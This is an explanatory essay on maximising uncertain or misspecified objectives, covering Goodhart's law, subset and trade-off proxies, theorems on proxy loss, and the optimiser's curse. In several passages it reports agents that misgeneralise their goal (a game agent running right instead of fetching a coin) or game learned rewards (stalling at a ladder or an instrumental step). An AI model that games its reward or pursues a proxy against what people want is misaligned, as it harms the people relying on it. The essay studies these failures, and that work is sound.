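# Maximising an objective whose definition is uncertain

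## What it means to define a target, and how a definition can be wrong

An optimiser compares possible actions and takes the one that scores highest on some stated quantity. Many AI systems work roughly this way, and so do some institutions, such as a school that reorganises itself around test scores or a government that sets policy to raise GDP. People pick quantities like these because what they care about is hard to measure or write down. How much good the optimiser does depends on how closely the quantity tracks what people wanted, and on how hard the optimiser pushes to raise it.

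A simple target for a machine that looks after welfare has two parts. Suppose the machine maximises

W = H − kS

where H is the total happiness of everyone affected, S is their total suffering, and k is the exchange rate, the number of units of happiness taken to outweigh one unit of suffering. If k is 1, a unit of each cancels out. If k is 10, a policy that adds one unit of suffering raises W only if it also adds more than ten units of happiness.

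W is the machine's proxy, the objective it works from. The true objective is whatever the designers or the people affected actually value, whether or not anyone can write it down, and any difference between the two is specification error. Optimisation pressure is how far the machine searches, or how far it departs from its starting behaviour, to raise the proxy. A machine that compares millions of ways to reorganise a society exerts far more pressure than one that picks the better of two existing health budgets, even if both use the same formula.

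We assume less than it might seem when we speak of a "true objective". The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, represents the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that affects how good things are, and true utility as a function of the whole list. Nobody has to be able to write that function down, and its units are arbitrary, so multiplying every value by the same positive number or adding a constant changes nothing of substance. Like anyone who writes H as a single total, Neth does assume that correct trade-offs exist, including between one person's well-being and another's.

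### Four kinds of error

The first way W can be wrong is by omission. W counts only happiness and suffering, so if people also value beauty, fairness or making their own decisions, W is a subset proxy, meaning that it leaves out at least one quantity that matters. In Neth's example, people care about happiness and beauty, but they maximise happiness alone because beauty is hard to measure. Once resources run short, maximising that proxy means giving up any amount of beauty for any gain in happiness, however small.

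A quantity can also appear in the formula under the wrong definition. Suppose the programmers define H as pleasant sensation, moment by moment, while the people affected meant something closer to a life that goes well by their own lights. A drug that keeps everybody mildly euphoric then scores very highly. The sensors may work perfectly in this case, because the fault lies in what the programmers told them to detect. (Which definition of happiness is the right one is a live dispute among the researchers who measure it.)

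Measurement error can occur even when the definition is right. Suppose the programmers correctly define H as people's satisfaction with their lives, and the machine estimates it from a survey. Some answers will be too high because of mood or politeness, and others too low. These errors might roughly cancel across programmes picked at random, but they stop cancelling when the machine looks for the programme with the highest estimate, because a programme can rank first through real merit or through errors in its favour. The more programmes the machine compares, the more likely it is that at least one has a large error in its favour.

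The same survey can involve either of these mistakes. If the designers treat the answers as happiness itself, they have a problem of definition, which a better questionnaire won't fix. A better questionnaire does help if they treat the answers as evidence about happiness. Neth's "correlated proxy" is a borderline case, in which people care about one feature but maximise another because they believe the two go together.

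That leaves the exchange rate. A trade-off proxy contains every quantity that matters but exchanges them at the wrong rate. Neth's version has a true utility of αx + βy, where the designers don't know the weights α and β and so maximise the plain sum x + y. In W the weight in question is k. Imagine a machine with k set to 1 that can do nothing, adopt policy A (10 more units of happiness, 3 more of suffering) or adopt policy B (4 more units of happiness, no suffering). By its formula A is worth 7 and B is worth 4, so it adopts A. What people get from that choice depends on the exchange rate they actually hold:

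| People's true exchange rate | True value of A | True value of B | Loss from choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | none |
| 1.9 | 4.3 | 4 | none |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | −2 | 4 | 6 |

An error of nearly a factor of two does no harm here, because A is still better than B. Above a true rate of 2, B is better, and each further unit of error loses three units of value. At a true rate of 4, people would have been better off had the machine done nothing. How much error in k is acceptable therefore depends on which policies are available, and can't be worked out from the formula alone.

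### Two meanings of efficiency

Engineers usually call a machine efficient if it raises its score quickly for the time or computing power it uses. This efficiency can be harmful when the score is a bad target, because the machine does damage sooner. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory makes a vast stock of bottles that nobody will buy, and its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

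The second meaning of efficiency is the share of the attainable gain in the true objective that maximising the proxy delivers:

Efficiency = (value reached − starting value) / (best attainable value − starting value)

All three values are measured by the true objective. An efficiency of 100% means the machine achieved everything possible, 0% means it made no improvement, and a negative figure means it made things worse. For the machine that chose policy A, efficiency is 25% if the true exchange rate is 3 and −50% if it is 4.

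Neth's happiness-and-beauty example shows how this figure changes as pressure rises. True utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and limited resources restrict the world to states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best attainable state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A machine that maximises x alone ends up at x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. Neth doesn't specify how the machine gets there, so the efficiencies below are calculated on the assumption that it first spends any idle resources on happiness and cuts into beauty only once they run out.

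| Starting state (x, y) | Starting value | When idle resources run out | When x is at its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6, efficiency 76% | 4.25, efficiency 9% |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58, efficiency 91% | 4.25, efficiency −272% |

From the first starting point, the machine achieves 89% of its possible gain in happiness without reducing beauty. Gaining the last quarter of a unit of happiness then removes both remaining units of beauty and nearly all of the benefit. This last stretch is overoptimisation, because the proxy still rises while the true objective falls. A designer who watched only x would see steady progress throughout.

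Both rows finish in exactly the same place, and yet one counts as a small success and the other as a disaster. The second world was already fairly good, so it had more to lose and less left to gain. The size of the −272% partly reflects the small denominator, since only 0.64 units of improvement were available to begin with, and the ratio has no value at all if the world starts at its best attainable state. It helps to look at the raw losses as well. Neth defines two of them. Ideal proxy loss is the best attainable value minus the value reached, and actual proxy loss is the starting value minus the value reached. Subtracting the second from the first gives the attainable gain, so

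Efficiency = 1 − ideal loss / (ideal loss − actual loss)

Rescaling the units of true utility changes the two losses but not the ratio, so the ratio is better for comparing cases.

### Where the idea came from

Wiener came to the problem through game-playing machines. The simplest ones he described gave numerical weights to things like pieces gained and mobility, and played the move with the highest total. More advanced ones adjusted the weights by reviewing past wins and losses, and in checkers these could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. But the rules of checkers define winning. Wiener then considered a learning machine that decides when to launch missiles. It could not learn from real wars, because enough wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to train on a war game, and if the game's rules for victory differed from what the country actually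 wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

He concluded that if a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can step in, its users had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". People tend to leave out the condition that nobody can step in. He argued that being able to stop the machine in principle is not enough, because its operators also need to learn in time that something is going wrong. On that view, the two meanings of efficiency are connected, because a machine that raises its proxy faster leaves less time to notice that the proxy is wrong.

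The economist Charles Goodhart encountered a related problem in central banking. British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing money in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, described it as troublesome to run. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. The familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is a later paraphrase. His own account in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) presents the remark as a humorous throwaway line, but it was based on an observation. The oil shock, high inflation and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have weakened many economic relationships anyway, but to Goodhart the breakdowns seemed worst among the quantities that the authorities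 had chosen as targets. This is suggestive, though it falls well short of a controlled comparison. It also concerns an economy in which people could change their behaviour in response to the policy, whereas Wiener's bottle factory fails without any such response.

Also in 1975, Steven Kerr applied the point to rewards inside organisations. The updated reprint, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), begins from the premise that most organisms find out which activities bring rewards and then do them, "or at least pretend to do" them, often to the near-exclusion of everything else. This premise illustrates two of the errors in W. A subset proxy leads people to neglect unrewarded activities, and pretence works only if the person giving rewards measures performance imperfectly.

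The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that if a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values, and the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those others. He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, where "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." In Neth's example, beauty competes with happiness for resources and adds nothing to the score, so maximising the score drives beauty to zero.

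Russell qualified his claim with the word "often". The post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that the claim isn't obviously true in every case. It is likely to hold when maximising the objective takes the tracked variables to values that would never occur naturally, but it might not hold if those variables only need to reach an ordinary, plausible level. A machine told to make W as large as possible is in the first situation. Theorists have since proved versions of Russell's claim under stated assumptions.

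### A system that learns a different goal

A machine can also fail people when its stated objective is good. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. The agent had been rewarded for getting the coin, but during training "get the coin" and "go right" called for the same behaviour, and it had learned to go right. This is usually called goal misgeneralisation.

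One can distinguish misgeneralisation from a wrongly specified objective by scoring the system's behaviour on the objective its designers wrote. The coin agent scores badly, which suggests misgeneralisation. A machine that keeps everyone euphoric on drugs scores very well under a formula that counts pleasant sensation, so the formula is at fault. The test doesn't settle every case, because an objective such as "maximise the rater's approval" has no clear value in situations that no rater will ever see. Researchers also disagree about how broadly the word "misgeneralisation" should apply.

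The remedies also differ, because a better definition of H or a more accurate k won't fix a machine that never learned to pursue W. How precisely W must be defined matters only if the machine maximises W. Neth's model also assumes a maximiser, though he acknowledges that treating AI systems as utility maximisers is controversial.

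## Theory: a quantity left out, or two quantities wrongly weighted

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned Russell's remark about unconstrained variables into a theorem. In their model, which Neth later took up, the world is a list of features and people want more of each. Every feature has a lower bound. Every feature also uses resources, and the machine can only reach states whose total resource use stays within a fixed limit. The machine's proxy rises with some features and doesn't depend on the rest, which makes it a subset proxy. The machine starts in a given state and moves through states within this limit until its proxy score is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about the route it takes.

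Under these assumptions, if the machine settles in a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound in that state. Suppose the machine tracks happiness, ignores beauty, and has settled in a state where beauty is above its minimum. Beauty takes resources, so the machine could remove a little of it and use the freed resources to increase happiness slightly. The new state would be within the resource limit and score higher, which contradicts the assumption that the machine had settled.

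The argument doesn't use true utility, so Neth extends it to correlated proxies. If people care only about x, and the machine maximises y because x and y were correlated in the past, x still ends at its minimum.

The argument works only if the features compete for resources. If people needed fewer resources to stay happy in beautiful surroundings, removing beauty could use up resources instead of freeing them, and the proof would fail. It also isn't always bad for a feature to end up at its minimum. Neth gives an example where the limit is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the machine maximises y alone. It ends with no x, which is also the best attainable state.

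### When the loss has no limit

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem, whether the damage can grow without limit depends on a condition called compactness. For any level of true utility u, consider all the states that are within the resource limit and have true utility of at least u, ignoring the lower bounds for the moment. Compactness requires this set to include its boundary and stay within a finite region, for every u. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or has true utility below u.

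By the theorem, compactness holds if and only if the following is true for every utility level u, every continuous proxy that tracks a subset of the features and increases with each of them, and every feature that proxy omits. If the omitted feature's lower bound is low enough, maximising the proxy eventually takes true utility to u or lower.

To see why compactness leads to loss, we can fix u and look only at the feasible states worth at least u. This set is closed and bounded, so the proxy has a highest score on it. If the omitted feature can still be lowered at the state with that score, then lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise a tracked feature increases the score. The highest score among all feasible states is therefore above the highest score among those worth at least u, and a machine that keeps raising its score has to move to states worth less than u.

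Neth has two objections to using this theorem to explain why proxies fail. One concerns the lower bounds. Compactness holds in his happiness-and-beauty example, but the machine that starts from (2, 2) leaves people slightly better off, because beauty can't fall below zero.

The table below shows how much the floor matters. It keeps Neth's example and the start at (2, 2), and changes only the lowest level that beauty can reach.

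| Lowest possible beauty | Final happiness | Final true utility | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 0.09 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 | −0.27 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 | −1.77 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | −3.66 |

Happiness can never exceed 4.32 in this world, however low beauty falls. If the floor on beauty is lowered from 0 to −10, the machine gives up ten units of beauty for about 0.07 units of happiness, because beauty doesn't appear in its score. A floor of about −0.26 is low enough to leave people worse off than at (2, 2).

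Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a sufficient condition for compactness that explains this pattern. They define a feature's sensitivity as the extra utility from a little more of the feature divided by its extra cost. Compactness holds if each feature's sensitivity never rises as the feature grows and eventually falls towards zero, if utilities and costs add up across features, and if the extra cost of a feature never drops below some positive amount. In Neth's example, the cost of beauty flattens out at very low levels, which breaks the last requirement, but the example is still compact, so the requirements are not necessary.

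### Utility with a floor, and Neth's alternative

Neth's other objection is that compactness excludes any true utility function with a lowest value. If utility can't fall below −1, for example, then every feasible state is worth at least −1, and the set of feasible states is unbounded once we ignore the lower bounds on features. But proxies can still fail when utility has a lower limit. Neth transforms the utility in his example to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks states. Compactness then fails, but the machine still goes to the same corner and misses the same best state.

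Even when there is a limit on how bad things can be, the loss can still be large. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) keeps true reward between −1 and 1 and places the threshold for catastrophe between two benchmarks. The upper benchmark is the best expected reward from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what the designers want, such as that of an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The lower benchmark is the best expected reward from a highly capable machine that maximises a reward unrelated to the designers' preferences. For a coding agent that looks after the software of an energy grid, the upper benchmark is the value of the grid as people run it today, so a catastrophe there would be a finite but very serious loss.

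Neth replaces compactness with two conditions on how much the omitted features matter. Minimal Balance holds if, in every attainable state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum, so under this condition the machine can't reach the best state. Actual Balance, which is stronger, holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Under Actual Balance, a machine that maximises a subset proxy leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing.

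In the happiness-and-beauty example, the best attainable state contains plenty of beauty, so Minimal Balance holds from either starting point. No attainable state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but fails at (2, 2), which is worth 4.

Neth's conditions also require less of true utility. Minimal Balance requires only a fact about which attainable states are best, and Actual Balance requires an ordering of states from worse to better. Compactness depends on the utility values themselves and fails if they are compressed into a finite range.

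However, Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. If we know that the machine will drive a feature to its minimum, and assume that any world with that feature at its minimum is worse than ours, little is left to prove. The condition is still useful because it identifies what we need to argue about. For example, the welfare target W = H − kS leaves out people's control over their own lives. Anyone who thinks W is safe to maximise despite this omission, in a world that fits the model, has to believe that some attainable world with no self-determination is at least as good as the present one. Some people do believe that. Neth supports the condition by arguing that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded, and gives the example of a university department that maximises its publication count. More papers can make up for each one being slightly less significant, but no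 number of papers can make up for significance falling to its minimum.

All these results concern the end of the process. Neth stresses that they give no rate, so a machine might do good for a long time before it does harm, or do harm immediately.

His two measures of proxy loss also help estimate how much a better definition would be worth. Suppose that finding and maximising the true utility function uses up c units of utility. Doing so is better than maximising the proxy if c is below the ideal proxy loss, which in the happiness-and-beauty example is about 2.40 from either start. The actual proxy loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2), where the negative loss is a gain. Someone who started at (2, 2) and noticed only this gain of 0.25 could therefore overlook a further possible gain of about 2.40, almost ten times as large.

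### Every quantity present, at the wrong rate

One might hope to escape all this by making the list of features complete. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, examine trade-off proxies that rise with every feature people value. (They also study machines that disagree with people about only a small share of states, which is closer to a problem of measurement or learning.)

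Their result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states from which nobody can raise one feature without lowering another. If the features' attainable values are bounded, then for any point on the frontier, including the one people like least, there is a trade-off proxy that moves the world to that point as optimisation pressure grows.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that runs a restaurant within a budget. Its goals are to serve many meals and to satisfy customers, and its data on both are accurate. Better ingredients mean happier customers but fewer meals, so the frontier runs from a few excellent meals to a great many bad ones. At the end with the most meals, satisfaction is completely sacrificed, yet some proxy that rises with both meals and satisfaction ranks that end highest.

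No attainable state is at least as good as the far end on both features and better on at least one. One can therefore draw an indifference curve (a line joining states that the machine scores equally) that meets the attainable region only at the far end. The curve bends tightly around the states that would be better than the far end on both features. Cross and colleagues prove that some continuous scoring rule has this indifference curve and rises with both features.

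A complete list still helps, because the machine ends up on the frontier and so won't pass up an improvement on every feature. With W, it will never pick a policy when another available policy has more happiness and less suffering. The worst frontier point is also usually better than the worst attainable state. For example, serving hundreds of bad meals is better than serving one bad meal, if people value meals at all. A trade-off proxy can produce the worst attainable state only if the frontier contains a point that isn't an all-round improvement on any other attainable state, as happens at two corners of a tilted rhombus. Cross and colleagues call this "possible, but not terribly natural".

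They also acknowledge that they prove only that bad proxies exist. Estimating how likely a training process is to produce one would require assumptions about the probability of different proxies. Their condition does not limit how wrong the exchange rates can be.

The restaurant machine that gives up all satisfaction may be giving an extra meal far more weight than its owners would. The theorem does not establish what happens when the relative weight of meals and satisfaction is only slightly wrong.

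### How an error in the weights becomes a loss

The following example doesn't come from Cross and colleagues. Suppose people value two things, a and b, at 2a + b, while the machine maximises a + 2b. Both a and b start at zero.

Let the frontier be a quarter circle, a² + b² = 1. The highest weighted sum on a circle lies in the direction of the weights themselves. The best state for people is therefore (0.89, 0.45), worth 2.24 to them, and the machine picks (0.45, 0.89), worth 1.79. Efficiency is 1.79 / 2.24 = 0.8. In general it equals the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the proxy's weights:

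Efficiency = (true weights · proxy weights) / (length of true weights × length of proxy weights)

For the weights above, this is (2×1 + 1×2) / (√5 × √5) = 4/5. The cosine falls slowly as the angle grows from zero, so an error of 10 degrees reduces the gain by only 1.5% of what is attainable.

If the frontier is instead the straight line a + b = 1, the machine puts everything into whichever good it weights more heavily. With weights of 1:2 it chooses b = 1, which is worth 1 to people, half the value of the best choice, a = 1.

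| Proxy's weights on a and b (true weights 2:1) | Efficiency, circular frontier | Efficiency, straight frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 : 1 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 1 : 1.1 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 1 : 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0 : 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

On the straight frontier, a large error in the weights can leave the value unchanged, while a slightly larger error can halve it. Improving the weights makes no difference unless the change crosses one of these jumps.

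The straight frontier is a fair picture of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later actions for less. With finitely many situations and actions, the possible policies form a flat-sided solid whose corners are policies that never choose at random. Total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so some corner always has the highest score, and changing the weights can move the best policy abruptly from one corner to another.

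Karwowski and colleagues use the same picture to explain overoptimisation. If the angle between the true and proxy rewards is below 90 degrees and the machine starts inside the solid, its first steps towards more proxy reward also raise true reward. When it hits a side, it has to turn and follow the surface, and the new direction may lower true reward. They also show that, with both rewards scaled to length 1 and an angle of θ between them, the final loss is at most D − d cos θ, where D is the greatest distance across the solid and d is the distance from the first policy to the last. This bound is loose when the machine travels only a short way. At θ = 0, the two rewards rank every policy identically and full optimisation loses nothing, but the bound can still be above zero.

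Economists arrived at the cosine earlier, through work on performance pay. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) considers an employee who divides effort between tasks at a cost of half the sum of the squared efforts. If the employee doesn't mind risk, the share of the best possible surplus achieved by paying on a distorted measure equals the square of the cosine. This share is 0.64 when the measure weights two tasks 2:1 and their value to the employer is weighted 1:2.

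The employer in Budde's set-up chooses the bonus rate, so the model also shows the effect of stronger incentives. With these weights, a rate of s produces a surplus of 4s − 2.5s², against a best possible 2.5. The surplus peaks at 1.6 when s is 0.8, falls to 1.5 at the full rate of 1, and reaches zero when s is 1.6. At higher rates the employee works even harder, but the two are jointly worse off than if no work had been done. An employer with a distorted measure should therefore use weaker incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multi Task Principal Agent Analyses*, built a model that can account for fixed wages even where employers have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

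The angle between the weights can be misleading when doing one task makes another easier or harder. In Budde's example, the employer values only the first task, but the measure counts both equally. The squared cosine is 0.5, yet the distorted measure delivers 0.75 of the best possible surplus, because each task makes the other easier and even a perfect measure would lead the employee to do some of both. The relevant angle is between the efforts the two measures produce.

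Leaving a feature out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the circular case covers omission too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a content recommender with four equally important features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of their values can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, reached when each feature is at 5. Maximising a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement raises those two to 7.07 each and leaves the others at zero, for a total of 14.1, or 71% of the best. With a hundred equally important features, tracking only one would achieve 10% of the best total.

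These percentages look good because they are measured from a start at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start their recommender with high diversity and well-being, and true utility ends lower than it began whichever two features it tracks. Wrong weights can also lower true utility. On the quarter circle, the machine with weights of 1:2 has an efficiency of 0.8 from zero, but about −0.03 from a start at (0.6, 0.6), which is already worth 1.8.

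If true utility is a weighted sum of good things that can't fall below zero, we can guarantee a share of the best attainable value for any shape of frontier. We first rescale the proxy so that none of its weights is too low. If none is then more than r times too high, the machine delivers at least 1/r of the best value. This is because the true value of the state it picks is at least that state's proxy score divided by r. The picked state's proxy score is at least as high as the best state's proxy score, which is at least the best state's true value. If the weights are off by no more than 10% relative to each other, people get at least about 91% of the best attainable value, measured from zero.

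The guarantee no longer holds if the proxy rewards something that has no value in itself, because no finite r covers a true weight of zero. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy is correct except that it also rewards an instrumental goal (a step towards the real goal) a twentieth as much as the real goal. After reaching the real goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so it gets a higher average proxy reward by staying at the step forever.

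It also fails for W, because suffering is subtracted. Suppose the machine uses k = 1 and people's true exchange rate is 1.1. One policy creates 1,050 units of happiness and 1,000 of suffering, and another creates 40 units of happiness and no suffering. The machine scores them at 50 and 40 and adopts the first. At people's true exchange rate, that policy is worth −50, so a 10% error in k produces an efficiency of −1.25. The error in the machine's valuation is the error in k multiplied by the total suffering, however small the net score. If both policies were a thousand times larger, the machine would make the same choice and the loss would be a thousand times greater.

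## Theory: a quantity measured or learned with error

In the last example, the machine used an exchange rate of 1 where people's true rate was 1.1. It overvalued the larger policy by 100 units and the smaller one by nothing, and people lost 90 units. A short inequality connects these figures. Write e(x) for the proxy's error at state x, meaning the proxy score minus the true value. Let b be the best state for people and m the state the machine picks. The machine scores m at least as highly as b, so

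true value of b + e(b) ≤ true value of m + e(m)

and therefore

loss = true value of b − true value of m ≤ e(m) − e(b)

In the welfare example the right-hand side is 100 − 0. If the error never exceeds ε in either direction, the right-hand side is at most 2ε, and so is the loss. This bound holds for any number of states and however hard the machine searches, so a proxy that is accurate to within a small ε everywhere is safe to maximise.

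Being accurate everywhere is hard, though. In W, the effect of a wrong k grows with total suffering, so even a tiny error in k can make ε large if policies can be arbitrarily large. Designers also rarely know ε. When they test a proxy on a sample of states, they learn its average error, but the loss depends on the error at two particular states, and the machine picks one of those partly because the proxy overvalues it. If the proxy is close to the true objective only on average, there is no bound like 2ε on the loss.

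### Accurate almost everywhere

Cross and colleagues also study proxies that are wrong about only a few states. In their finite model, people and the machine both value each state on a scale from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best imaginable. Training guarantees only that the two valuations differ on at most a certain share of the states. If people regard no state as perfect, a single wrong state is enough for disaster, because the proxy can agree with people everywhere else but give their worst state a score of 1, and a maximiser would choose that state.

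Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that controls a railway junction. Two trains approach, and the machine can send each one straight on or make it turn. Turning slows a train, and if both turn they crash.

| Setting | Value to people | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

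This proxy is accurate for three of the four settings. A network with 20 two-way switches has more than a million settings, so a proxy for it could be accurate for more than 99.9999% of them, and maximising it could still lead to the worst one.

The result is milder if people regard some states as perfect (and their values take at least three levels). No score can exceed 1, so a perfect state that the proxy scores correctly at least ties for first place. To guarantee the worst outcome, the proxy has to misscore every perfect state and at least one more. If a tenth of all states are perfect, a proxy that misscores less than a tenth can't guarantee the worst outcome. It might still lead to it, because an optimiser could choose a bad state that ties with a perfect one. Cross and colleagues count a proxy as catastrophic only if every kind of optimiser ends up at the worst value.

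A rare error in the proxy may go unnoticed until the optimisation pressure is high. Suppose a million states have true values spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and one further state has a true value of 0 but a proxy score of 1. The machine chooses each state with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score), where λ is the optimisation pressure. This is one of the optimisers that Cross and colleagues describe.

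| Pressure λ | Chance of picking the wrongly scored state | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.01% | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 66% | 0.30 |
| 150 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

As the pressure rises to 50, the true value nearly doubles, and fewer than one in a hundred choices are of the wrong state. At 150, almost all the true value is gone, although the proxy score is higher than at any lower pressure.

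Cross and colleagues also prove a continuous version, in which a state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The designers choose a tolerance and a permitted failure rate, both as small as they like. They accept a proxy if its error on randomly sampled states exceeds the tolerance less often than the permitted rate. For every true objective, some proxy passes this test and still leads a maximiser to the worst state.

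The proof builds the proxy by adding a thin spike to the true objective at its lowest point. For example, suppose the state of the world is a number x between 0 and 1, and its true value is x. The proxy starts at 1 when x is 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 0.001, and then rises linearly to 0.99 at x = 1. It is within 0.01 of the truth for 99.9% of states, but its highest score is at the worst state. A tester who checks 1,000 random states has a 37% chance of missing the spike. Checking the worst state would help only a little, because the spike could be right beside it.

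### How likely are such errors?

Like the trade-off theorem, these results show only that catastrophic proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues concede that their spike is "not particularly natural", and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They mention evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, which would make isolated spikes less likely. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, so this evidence doesn't settle the probability.

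The theorems may be more than curiosities, because in a world that takes many numbers to describe, a region can be broad in every direction and still take up almost no space. With 100 numbers, fewer than one in 10³⁰ possible states have every number in the lower half of its range. Random testing would almost certainly miss an error confined to those states, even if the error didn't look like a spike.

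*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) also describes a case closer to ordinary statistics, in which an analyst predicts outcomes from the strength of a treatment and then chooses the strength with the best prediction. The model is accurate and calibrated, the past data come from random assignment, and the analyst uses separate data to fit and to evaluate the model. Despite these usual precautions, the chosen treatment achieves nothing, while its predicted outcome can be arbitrarily high, because the model has little data near the chosen strength. The example is stylised, but the paper argues that similar errors occur in ordinary linear regression with many variables where data are sparse.

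Average accuracy gives some protection if the machine stays close to the conditions of the test. If the machine makes no state more than c times as likely as it was in the test sample, its average error is at most c times the average error in the sample. With a sample error of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, a c of 10 limits the average error to 0.01, but a c of 1,000 allows an average error as large as the whole scale.

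The same caution applies to a bound in *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026), a position paper from Alibaba. The bound uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. Suppose reward lies between −C and C, and the divergence between the outcomes as a verifier (an automatic checker) represents them and the true outcomes is at most ε. The average reward under the two can then differ by at most C√(2ε). With C = 1, a divergence of 0.02 allows a gap of 0.2, and halving the gap requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. But the bound has to apply to the outcomes the machine produces after optimisation, and a test carried out beforehand measures different outcomes.

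Learned rewards can also go wrong in places that a machine reaches easily. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a common way to learn a reward from human choices. A person compares two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. The learning algorithm assumes that

probability of picking A = 1 / (1 + e^(R_B − R_A))

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards earned during each stretch. Real people also prefer a stretch that ends in a promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet. The algorithm can fit those choices only by giving the position itself a reward.

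In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A system trained on a reward learned in this way stalled at the top of the ladder. This is the confusion of means with ends described earlier, and here it arises from sensible human answers. Collecting more answers won't remove the confusion while the algorithm keeps the same assumption. Van Roy describes a model that adds the expected future reward from the final position to each stretch's total, so that the algorithm can learn the two separately.

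### Random error and the optimiser's curse

Measurement error is less harmful if it is random and unrelated to true value. Suppose a machine scores 1,000 welfare programmes whose true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is the programme's true value plus an independent, normally distributed error. The errors vary about as much as the true values, so scores and true values have a correlation of 0.7.

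With perfect measurement, the best of 1,000 programmes would be worth 3.24 on average. Errors increase the standard deviation of the scores to 1/0.7, so the highest score averages 3.24/0.7 = 4.63. The true value of the top-scoring programme averages only 0.7 × 3.24 = 2.27.

| Programmes compared | Highest score | True value of the pick | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.20 | 1.08 | 1.54 |
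| 1,000 | 4.63 | 2.27 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.95 | 3.40 | 4.86 |

Comparing more programmes makes the winning score more misleading, but it also leads to a better choice. True value never falls, so this isn't overoptimisation. Efficiency, measured from an average programme, equals the correlation, 70%, however many programmes the machine compares.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing treatments after randomised experiments, distinguishes the gap between the winner's estimate and its true value (here 4.63 − 2.27 = 2.36) from the regret of not choosing the best option (here 3.24 − 2.27 = 0.97). Multiplying every score by 0.49, the square of the correlation, removes the gap but doesn't change the ranking, so the regret stays at 0.97 unless someone measures the programmes better.

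Decision analysts call the first gap the optimiser's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, traces the name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. They recommended Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards the value expected before measurement. A simple example is multiplying each estimate by 0.49.

The 2006 paper understated the problem because of a simulation error. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures for three options measured with errors of one standard deviation.

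| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment, 2006 | Average disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
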